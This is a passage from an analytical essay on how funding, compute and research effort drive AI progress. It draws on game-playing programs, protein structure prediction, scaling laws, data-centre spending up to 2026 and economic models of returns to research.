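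After the match, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch, using the final code and settings. This run, called Rerun, needed 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original run's total, and its network won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Most of the original compute had therefore gone into training through a series of game updates, design changes and mistakes. The team made more than twenty major changes to a network already in training, because starting again each time would have been too slow. Berner and colleagues stress that nobody could have begun with Rerun, since its settings came from lessons learned in the first run, but a group that copies a result can skip much of that earlier training.

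Adding machines also sped up training less than proportionally. In tests of early training, a batch of game data eight times larger let the network reach the same skill about 2.5 times sooner. Since each batch needed eight times the hardware, the faster run used roughly three times as much computing in total. A laboratory in a hurry may accept the extra computing, but a small project usually does not have that option.

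StarCraft has an earlier record, from yearly tournaments for bots that played the original 1998 game. Hobbyists and university groups wrote most of the entries. In 2017 Facebook entered one of these tournaments with a team of AI researchers and finished sixth, behind three leading bots written by lone programmers. The next year a team from Samsung won and Facebook came second, so the companies overtook the hobbyists, but under ordinary tournament conditions and after a failed first attempt.

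DeepMind chose the sequel, StarCraft II. Its program AlphaStar first imitated human games and then improved in a league, where some programs trained specifically to find the weaknesses of others. Each of a dozen programs trained on 32 of Google's tensor processing units for 44 days. By late 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, far beyond the level of the 2017 bots, the best of which had lost every game to a Korean professional. But those bots played the original StarCraft through a different interface, and AlphaStar was not clearly better than the very best human players. Its results support the claim that funding speeds progress but don't show by how much.

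### Protein structure

Protein structure prediction is the best answer to the objection that these games show only what happens when a company enters an area where few people were trying. Academics had worked for decades on predicting the shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. Since 1994 they have competed every two years in CASP, a blind contest in which the organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose measured structures are not yet public.

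DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, and its system AlphaFold came first in the category for proteins with no known relative to copy from. It predicted 24 of 43 such structures to high accuracy, against 14 for the next best group. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist working on the same problem, judged shortly afterwards that the field had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. The contests are two years apart, so that is four years of progress in two, or a jump of only two years in the units AI Impacts uses.

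AlQuraishi was more struck by who had built AlphaFold. He estimated that dozens of academic groups, with researchers probably numbering in the low hundreds, were working on protein structure, while DeepMind's team had about ten people, most of them specialists in machine learning. He contrasted the field with Go, where only a handful of researchers had been active. He thought the result exposed an inefficiency in academic science, because academic groups compete and are slow to share ideas, while DeepMind's researchers could share theirs as they worked. He also pointed out that AlphaFold built on two ideas from the academic groups: using related sequences to infer which parts of a protein touch, and using deep networks to find those contacts.

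The real break with the past came at CASP14 in 2020, when a redesigned AlphaFold typically placed the protein's backbone within about 1 ångström of its measured position, while the next best method was off by 2.8. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Training the final network took about eleven days on 128 processor cores of Google's own design, and a well-equipped university could have found comparable compute. It would have had more trouble finding the compute to test the designs that failed, and two more years of full-time work from a team whose paper has 34 authors. This still can't be called a pure case of talent, because nobody outside DeepMind knows how much compute those two years of trials used.

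### Better methods on small budgets

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, were a tiny team with a very large computer, a combination missing from the history of Go. In 2017 their program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which a player may bet any amount. According to the university, Libratus used around 15 million core hours to prepare (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour) and ran on 1,400 cores during play. Two experts could evidently use a supercomputer well without a large staff, at least in a game with rules as compact as poker's.

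Two years later, Brown and Sandholm used far less computing to build Pluribus. Their paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, reports that it beat leading professionals at six-player poker, where much of the theory behind two-player programs no longer gives guarantees. According to Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, Pluribus trained for eight days, used 12,400 core hours, and played on one node of the centre's computer, compared with 50 for Libratus. *Let’s Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, quotes the paper's estimate that the training would cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus used about 1,200 times as many core hours, which would have cost about $174,000 at the same rate.

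Pluribus achieved this saving by preparing only a coarse plan for the whole game, small enough to fit in a single machine's memory, and refining it during play by searching a limited distance ahead. Libratus had searched to the end of the hand. For each decision, Pluribus also calculated how it would play every hand it might hold, so that its bets did not reveal its cards. Brown said he didn't think anybody had expected it to be so cheap.

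However, Brown and Sandholm built the cheap program after the expensive one, and the $144 does not include the cost of whatever they learned from the earlier program.

A funded laboratory fell short at Stratego, which makes the game a harder case for the view that large budgets bring progress. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible configurations, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Unlike a poker program, a Stratego program therefore cannot list everything the opponent might have. Before DeepMind began working on the game, the bots were barely at amateur level. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, had written one for his master's thesis in 2007. DeepMind's system, DeepNash, later had 34 authors, including de Boer.

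Google DeepMind (2022) announced that Stratego had "now been mastered", citing DeepNash's all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, counting DeepNash among efforts that cost millions of dollars in computing but left the top human players ahead.

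Their own program, Ataraxos, has a better claim. In July 2025 it played twenty games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The program could not adapt to Niemeijer's play, though he could study its habits between games. At the world championship that followed, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. The five researchers, from four American universities, trained its playing networks on 16 H100 graphics processors for a week and another network on four of them for four days. Training took about 3,000 processor hours and cost a few thousand dollars.

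Part of the improvement came from the learning rule. When a program learns a game of hidden information by playing itself, it tends to cycle through the same strategies. It finds a trick, then a counter to that trick, then a counter to the counter, which the original trick beats. Sokota and colleagues damped this cycling by penalising play that became too predictable and by limiting how far each update could move the program. They started with a strong penalty and large updates while the program was weak, then reduced both as it improved. If they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast and then stopped learning.

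They also found a way to search. The extra network predicts the hidden pieces from the game so far. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many plausible arrangements from those predictions, simulates some of the play that would follow each candidate move, and shifts its choice towards the moves that turn out well. DeepNash did not use this kind of search.

The researchers also reduced the computing time that training required. They wrote a simulator that ran entirely on the graphics processor, at about 10 million moves a second, and trained the program only on moves that it rated much better or much worse than it had predicted. This filter made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, for reasons they could not explain, made the program stronger. Lower-precision numbers made self-play about three times faster.

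The price covers only the final run and leaves out the trials that produced its settings, as well as five researchers' time. Their chips were also newer than DeepMind's. But even if the price were ten times higher, it would still be in the tens of thousands of dollars, and the result was better than the one that had cost millions. I don't see how the size of the budget could have decided the outcome in this case.

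Other small teams have since had similar success. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, and it led the public ranking in all ten weeks of its trial. They too used a very fast simulator and trained only on the most informative moves, which halved the computation needed for each round. The project began as a master's thesis, according to Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, but Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, one of the first poker programs to beat professionals. No large laboratory had made a serious attempt on Generals.io, so the case shows that a superhuman program can now be built with little money,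 but not that a large budget would have been wasted.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, built a superhuman program without a training run of their own. The program, Obscuro, runs on consumer hardware and plays Fog of War chess, in which a player sees only some of the opponent's pieces. It searches during the game and judges positions with the evaluation function of Stockfish, a free program for ordinary chess. Obscuro was inexpensive partly because it reused the extensive work the chess community had already put into that function.

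### ARC-AGI

The borrowing is even more obvious in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant it to reward quick learning over memorised knowledge. For five years, the main record came from public contests with prize money and a strict limit on computing. The winning entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024.

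In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on a comparable hidden set, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much run-time compute. The contest rules would not have allowed a team to run either version, so the rise from 53.5% to 75.7% partly reflects the difference in rules. Deep Blue's rating would have raised the same problem on a list of desktop programs. o3 was also not built only for these puzzles, so it is hard to say how much of its development cost to attribute to this result.

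On the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the order briefly reversed. In February 2026 Johan Land, working as an individual, scored 72.9%, higher than any single model from a laboratory, by putting each puzzle to the laboratories' own models many times and combining their answers. Within days Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Land's result shows that a person with a good idea can get more out of a model than its maker has. But he needed the laboratories' models to take the lead and had no way to keep it once a better one appeared, so it would be odd to count him as a small project in the way Fotland was.

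### What the choice of cases does to the result

StarCraft, Dota 2 and protein structure support the claim that funding speeds progress. I would give most weight to protein structure, because a large field was already working on it and the contest was blind. Deep Blue supports the weaker claim that money can raise a record once. Stratego and the step from Libratus to Pluribus show that a better method can reduce the budget needed by a factor of hundreds or more, though in both cases the system with the smaller budget followed one with a larger budget.

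These cases are not a random sample, since people remember AlphaFold and OpenAI Five because they won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories put large teams on twenty problems, get well ahead of the old trend on five, and quietly drop the others. Anyone who then collects famous examples will find five successes and no failures, although the true success rate is one in four. Such collections usually leave out results like Facebook's sixth place in StarCraft, and DeepNash would probably count as a plain success today if nobody had built Ataraxos.

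The same filter applies to small projects, perhaps more strongly. Thousands of research groups can afford to spend a few thousand dollars, and most low-budget attempts at hard games presumably produce weak programs and go unpublished. Ataraxos shows that a small budget can be enough, but not how often it is.

Timing is a less obvious source of bias in comparisons of progress before and after large funding. Laboratories choose when to enter a contest, and they have reason to enter when the problem looks close to being solved. Neural networks were already improving Go programs before AlphaGo, and academic groups had begun applying deep networks to proteins before 2018. Some of the progress that followed would have happened without the funding, though later, but a simple before-and-after comparison counts all of it as an effect of the funding.

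These fields are also unusual in that every game here has a simulator that can produce millions of practice matches, and every contest has a score from which a team can see at once whether a change has helped. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to decision problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Without one, a team doesn't have the same practice data to work with, however many processors it has or however clever its learning rule is.

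## How a larger compute budget raises capability

With a fast simulator, one person can also train hundreds of programs that differ only in size and training time, play them against each other, and measure how their ratings rise with the compute used. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has very few rules, and Jones could make it harder or easier by changing the size of the board.

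### Elo and the logarithm of compute

Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved snapshots throughout training and rated them in matches of 1,024 games. The training took only about 500 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards.

For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. With very little compute, the networks play no better than random. Past a threshold, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points, until play is perfect and the curve flattens. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of their games, though Jones puts the figure at roughly two thirds.

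Paul Christiano pointed him to a toy model that behaves in almost the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds the highest number two times in three, and in general the odds of winning equal the ratio of the budgets. On the Elo scale, a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400), so

D = 400 × log₁₀(C₁ / C₂),

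where C₁ and C₂ are the two budgets. That is a logarithmic law with a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase, not far from the 500 that Jones measured. If learning a game resembles a search through possible strategies, a player has to try as many again as it has tried so far to get the next equal gain. Jones says that the match may be a coincidence. But Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also found Elo rising with the logarithm of compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

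Training compute and run-time compute can substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute made up for a search about fifteen times smaller during play, until there was no search left to cut. At that ratio, doubling run-time compute adds about 130 Elo points in Hex, slightly more than the roughly 100 in the Go experiments that Grace collected. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less run-time compute than training compute. His explanation for the ratio is that a search during play has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

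The logarithmic law holds only between the compute needed to beat random play and the compute needed for perfect play, and both thresholds rise as the game gets harder. Each step up in board size multiplied the first by four and the second by seven. A small project that falls short of the first threshold gets nothing for its money, even if compute would have been good value above it. Jones found no sudden leaps in performance, but he warns that progress may be this smooth only in games with such simple rules.

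Language models have no equivalent of perfect play, so researchers measure how badly a model predicts text. Part of that error is irreducible, because nobody could predict every word. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the reducible error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.093. Ten times the compute therefore left 81% of the reducible error, and another tenfold increase left 81% of that. As in Hex, a gain of a given size requires multiplying the compute budget, rather than adding a fixed amount to it.

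Cunningham and colleagues use a general capability index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the compute used for leading models has multiplied every year. But models that do not reason step by step before answering gained only 6 points a year, so training compute does not fully explain the rise.

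### What a sudden rise in budget is worth

Suppose that effective compute at the leading laboratories grows by a factor g every year. After t years it has gone from E to E × g^t. A laboratory that multiplies its budget by k at the start has k × E × g^t instead. Since k equals g^(ln k / ln g), this is the level that the others will reach after a further

years gained = ln k / ln g.

The formula assumes only that capability depends on effective compute. It would hold even if the relationship were not logarithmic.

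A laboratory gains less time from a budget advantage when its field is already moving fast. If its budget suddenly grows a hundredfold, ln k is 4.61. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, g is 5 and the laboratory gains 4.61/1.61, or about 2.9 years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, g is 15 and the gain is 4.61/2.71, or about 1.7 years. With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, the gain falls to 1.2 years. Where effective compute only doubles each year, the same budget increase gains 6.6 years, which is one reason a company's money makes a much more noticeable difference among small projects.

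The gain comes only once. If the laboratory's budget then grows at the same rate as everyone else's, it stays 1.7 years ahead. If it holds the budget at the new level, rivals whose compute grows fivefold a year will match it after 2.9 years. To speed up progress permanently, the laboratory has to raise g, and the pace rises only with the logarithm of g. Doubling the yearly growth of training compute from fivefold to tenfold takes g from 15 to 30 and speeds up progress by about 26%. After five years, the laboratory would need 32 times as much compute as on the old path.

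Construction time also reduces the gain. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, rivals will have 29 times as much by then. A laboratory that orders a hundred times today's compute will therefore have only 3.4 times as much as its rivals when the site opens, a lead of about nine months on training compute alone. It can shorten the wait by renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre.

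### Methods that pay off at scale

The calculation so far uses one number for algorithmic efficiency at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. They describe a new method by a function f(C). Where the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). If f is constant, all budgets benefit equally, but if it grows with C, larger budgets benefit more.

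In one study, researchers took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern features with older ones to measure how much compute each feature saved. Most of the modern features gave less than a twofold gain, and their combined benefit hardly changed with scale. Because the gains overlapped, these features and the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an earlier design, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

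The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. A Transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their 2023 figure for notable AI models in general rather than the very best ones, and estimated a 352-fold gain there. The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers split a compute budget between model size and training text. It made little difference to small models but gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of an estimated 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The total gain works out to about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat less than the 2.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the same research.

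At 10¹⁶ operations, a budget within reach of almost anyone, better methods may have given only a 20-fold gain over the same period. Ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, would have given 32-fold. Small projects may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from better methods. They may also struggle to recognise a good method, because an idea that helps a lot at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

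If this is right, a larger budget moves a laboratory further ahead than the formula ln k / ln g predicts with g at 15. In the extreme case, the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency happens only because training compute grows fivefold each year. A laboratory that multiplies its compute by 100 would then immediately get the algorithmic gains that go with that scale, and would move ahead by ln 100 / ln 5, or 2.9 years, rather than the 1.7 years the formula gives with g at 15. The true figure is probably between the two, since some new methods help at every scale.

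The evidence for these factors is weaker than their precision implies. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results for 2023 depend on extending a curve far beyond the data. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and left out everything after 2023, including most of the work on reasoning models.

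*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed statistics on hundreds of published models and reached the opposite conclusion. It tested equations in which better algorithms make performance rise more steeply with scale, and found a negligible effect. However, models grew larger in the same years that algorithms improved, so records of published models cannot easily separate the two. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Whitfill that corrects for this and may cut Ho's overall estimate of a 22,000-fold gain by about a factor of ten. Controlled experiments avoid the problem, which is a reason to take the scale dependence seriously, but nobody has run them at anything near the scale in question.

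Secrecy could put small projects at a further disadvantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the possibility that leading companies keep their best methods secret, which would slow efficiency gains for everyone else.

### Compute and spending up to late 2026

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition network at the start of that period. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the finding should make people less hopeful about AI, because if the progress of those years had taken so much compute, each further multiplication of compute would produce less progress than they had assumed. The argument resembles Brundage's adjustment for AlphaGo's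 hardware.

Others doubted that the growth could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined how long companies could pay for it. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 essay summarising his argument, estimated that firms the size of Google and Amazon could sustain it for roughly two and a half more years. In a 2022 study with the same title as OpenAI's, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted an early slowdown because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large runs were hard to spread over many processors. CSET thought the slowdown might already have begun.

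These forecasts were half right. Growth slowed, but Epoch AI estimates that it has still been about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), enough to multiply the compute of leading language models by about 10,000. Companies were willing to pay far more than the sceptics expected. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate, and spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

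Nobody outside the laboratories can confirm that training runs kept to this trend in 2026. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 7,500 times what OpenAI Five used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the leading closed models are limited after early 2025. The evidence for 2026 is indirect and comes from spending and construction.

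According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. This spending also pays for experiments and serving customers, so increases do not translate directly into larger training runs.

The companies that build most of the data centres spend far more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion:

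| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

The largest single sites now draw as much power as a city. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 ranks first in computing power, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. However, a laboratory may not devote a whole site to one training run.

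### What limits further growth

Training compute has grown faster than single sites, partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Combined with 3.3-fold annual growth in single sites, that would raise training compute about 4.6-fold a year. Runs cannot keep lengthening for long, because a laboratory that trains for a very long time is stuck with the chips and methods it had at the start. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, around 2027. If runs then stopped lengthening, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless laboratories used more chips at once.

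Leading AI companies can quadruple their compute each year for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share will become about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow hardly faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that, even with better chips, fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would bring spending to $4 trillion in 2029, and Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

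Capital is already becoming harder to find. According to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four big spenders lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their results, and that Alphabet and Meta were seeking $85 billion and $95 billion in new equity. Spending may still rise. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for 2027.

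Money also takes time to turn into working chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Power limits the size of sites. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, little more than twice the present record.

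Slower budget growth would not stop progress. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for some years, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers would keep improving algorithms. The table uses the formula to estimate roughly what would change. It compares today's fivefold growth in training compute with 2.5-fold growth, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing, and with 1.49-fold growth, the rate that better chips alone would provide on a constant budget. The first pair of results assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year however fast compute grows, and the second pair assumes that all algorithmic gains depend on growing compute.

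| Yearly growth of training compute | Pace of progress (algorithms independent of scale) | Years gained from a hundredfold budget | Pace of progress (algorithms dependent on scale) | Years gained from a hundredfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 100% | 1.7 | 100% | 2.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 74% | 2.3 | 57% | 5.0 |
| 1.49-fold | 55% | 3.1 | 25% | 11.5 |

With flat budgets, progress would run at between a quarter and a little over half of its present pace. The range is wide almost entirely because the question of scale dependence is unsettled. A laboratory that could still find a hundred times the money would gain a lead of more years than it would today, because its rivals would need longer to multiply their own compute by the same factor. Where the logarithmic law holds, though, its gain in capability would be no larger than before, because each of those years would contain less progress.

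## How researchers and experiments produce better algorithms

The estimates for flat budgets assumed that algorithmic efficiency either kept tripling every year or rose only with training compute. In practice, researchers have to find better algorithms, and they need experiments to tell which ideas work. A lab that hires ten times as many researchers, or gives its researchers ten times as many chips to experiment on, should find improvements sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast the easy improvements run out and how well researchers and experiments can substitute for each other.

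### The Jones equation

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones (not the author of the Hex experiments) proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Applied to algorithms, it reads

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency and I is research effort. Growth means the proportional rate, so a value of 0.5 stands for 50% a year. The other symbols are constants:

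- λ (lambda) measures what extra effort adds at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. It is usually smaller, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0, past success makes no difference. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the pace.
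- θ (theta) sets the overall scale and depends on the units in which one measures effort.

Suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_I and efficiency at a steady rate g_A. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so the push from growing effort, λ × g_I, has to cancel the drag from harder problems, β × g_A. It follows that

g_A / g_I = λ / β = r.

This ratio, r, measures the returns to research effort. It is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. In a field where r is 0.5, effort has to grow by 20% a year to keep efficiency growing by 10% a year.

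The equation also gives the size of the temporary speed-up that follows a one-time increase in effort. If effort rises to k times what it would have been and stays at that multiple, progress is k^λ times as fast at first. By the time growth has fallen back to its former rate, efficiency is k^r times as high as it would have been.

### Estimates from Stockfish

Few projects publish the frequent measurements of both effort and efficiency needed to estimate λ and β separately, but the free chess program Stockfish does. Its developers test proposed changes on volunteers' computers through a platform called Fishtest, which keeps a public count of the tests. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the number of tests completed per day from 2013 to 2024 to measure effort.

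To measure efficiency, they used 255 ratings of successive versions of the program. They converted each Elo gain into an equivalent saving in computation, based on the program's results at different speeds. On their scale, 99 Elo points equal a halving of the computation needed, close to the 100 points per doubling that Grace found in Go.

The best fit was β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, which gives r = 0.825. Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. With ten times as many tests, progress is at first about 2.5 times as fast (10^0.392), and efficiency ends up about 6.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been (10^0.825).

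The gain takes years to arrive. If efficiency in a field with these constants had been doubling every year, a tenfold increase in effort would put the field 2.1 times ahead of its old path after one year, 5.2 times after five and 6.4 times after ten. The final lead equals 2.7 years of progress at the old rate. By comparison, ten times the training compute raises effective compute tenfold as soon as the chips are running.

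Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in its number of tests gives r = 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This simpler calculation is valid only if both quantities are growing at steady rates. According to the fitted constants, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The rest was presumably temporary, coming from easy gains in the early years and one very large improvement in 2020. AI research is at least as far from a steady state, since its staff and compute have multiplied within a few years, so the same calculation could overstate its returns too.

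The large improvement in 2020 came from NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. The basic equation can't produce such a sudden jump, because in it efficiency responds smoothly to effort. Erdil and colleagues had to add random jumps to the model, and even then its simulated histories rarely contained one as big. When they tested how well the model predicted later data, they deliberately included 2020 in the data used for fitting, because a model fitted only to earlier years would have assigned almost no probability to a jump of that size.

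Neural networks that evaluate positions had been central to AlphaGo four years earlier, so some of the research behind the jump probably took place outside the Stockfish project and was not included in the count of tests.

That count measures experiments, so a volunteer who leaves a computer running overnight adds to it without contributing an idea, while a programmer who thinks of a much better way to evaluate positions adds almost nothing. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what Stockfish would gain from more programmers. Volunteers may also donate more computing time when progress looks promising, so progress may partly cause the testing as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. Their evidence that tests affect progress at all is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but weaker than they would like.

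For other kinds of software, they did count people, specifically those who had written research papers on the subject. They had only one overall figure for progress in each field, so they combined it with deliberately vague prior assumptions. The ranges in the table cover 90% of the resulting probability, except the range for chess, which is based on the standard error of 0.15.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | 90% range | r from dividing growth rates |
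|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |

Whether r is above or below 1 will matter a great deal once AI systems do research, but the data for most of these fields don't show which it is. The figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning may also overstate what people contribute. Researchers in those fields had far more computing power for experiments by the end of the period, so figures based on author counts include any progress that came from the extra experiments.

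More data might not help. Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of data on the productivity of the US economy, but research effort and productivity had risen so nearly in step that the data provided only about as much information as three independent observations. They could not rule out that research effort, as economists usually measure it, had no effect on productivity. AI labs have increased their staff, compute and efficiency together, which creates the same problem.

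### Researchers and experiments

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, although a laboratory buys it in two main forms, researchers and experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), says how easily one can replace the other. Economists commonly combine the inputs with the formula

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

K is compute for research and L is the number of researchers. The equal weights of ½ are for illustration.

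Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of researchers and compute, which together produce one unit of effort, then hires more researchers but buys no more chips. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times as many researchers produce 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8 units of effort. Further hiring cannot raise effort above 2 units.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
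|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is above 1, researchers can keep making up for missing compute, perhaps by designing better experiments or getting more out of small ones. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually caps progress. Whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2 makes a moderate difference for the tenfold increase in staff that a laboratory might manage by hiring, but an enormous one for the thousandfold increase that might be possible if AI systems did the work.

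The elasticity also affects how laboratories divide their spending between researchers and compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much, and one with an elasticity of 0 will change nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this relationship to estimate σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year.

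Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the laboratories bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

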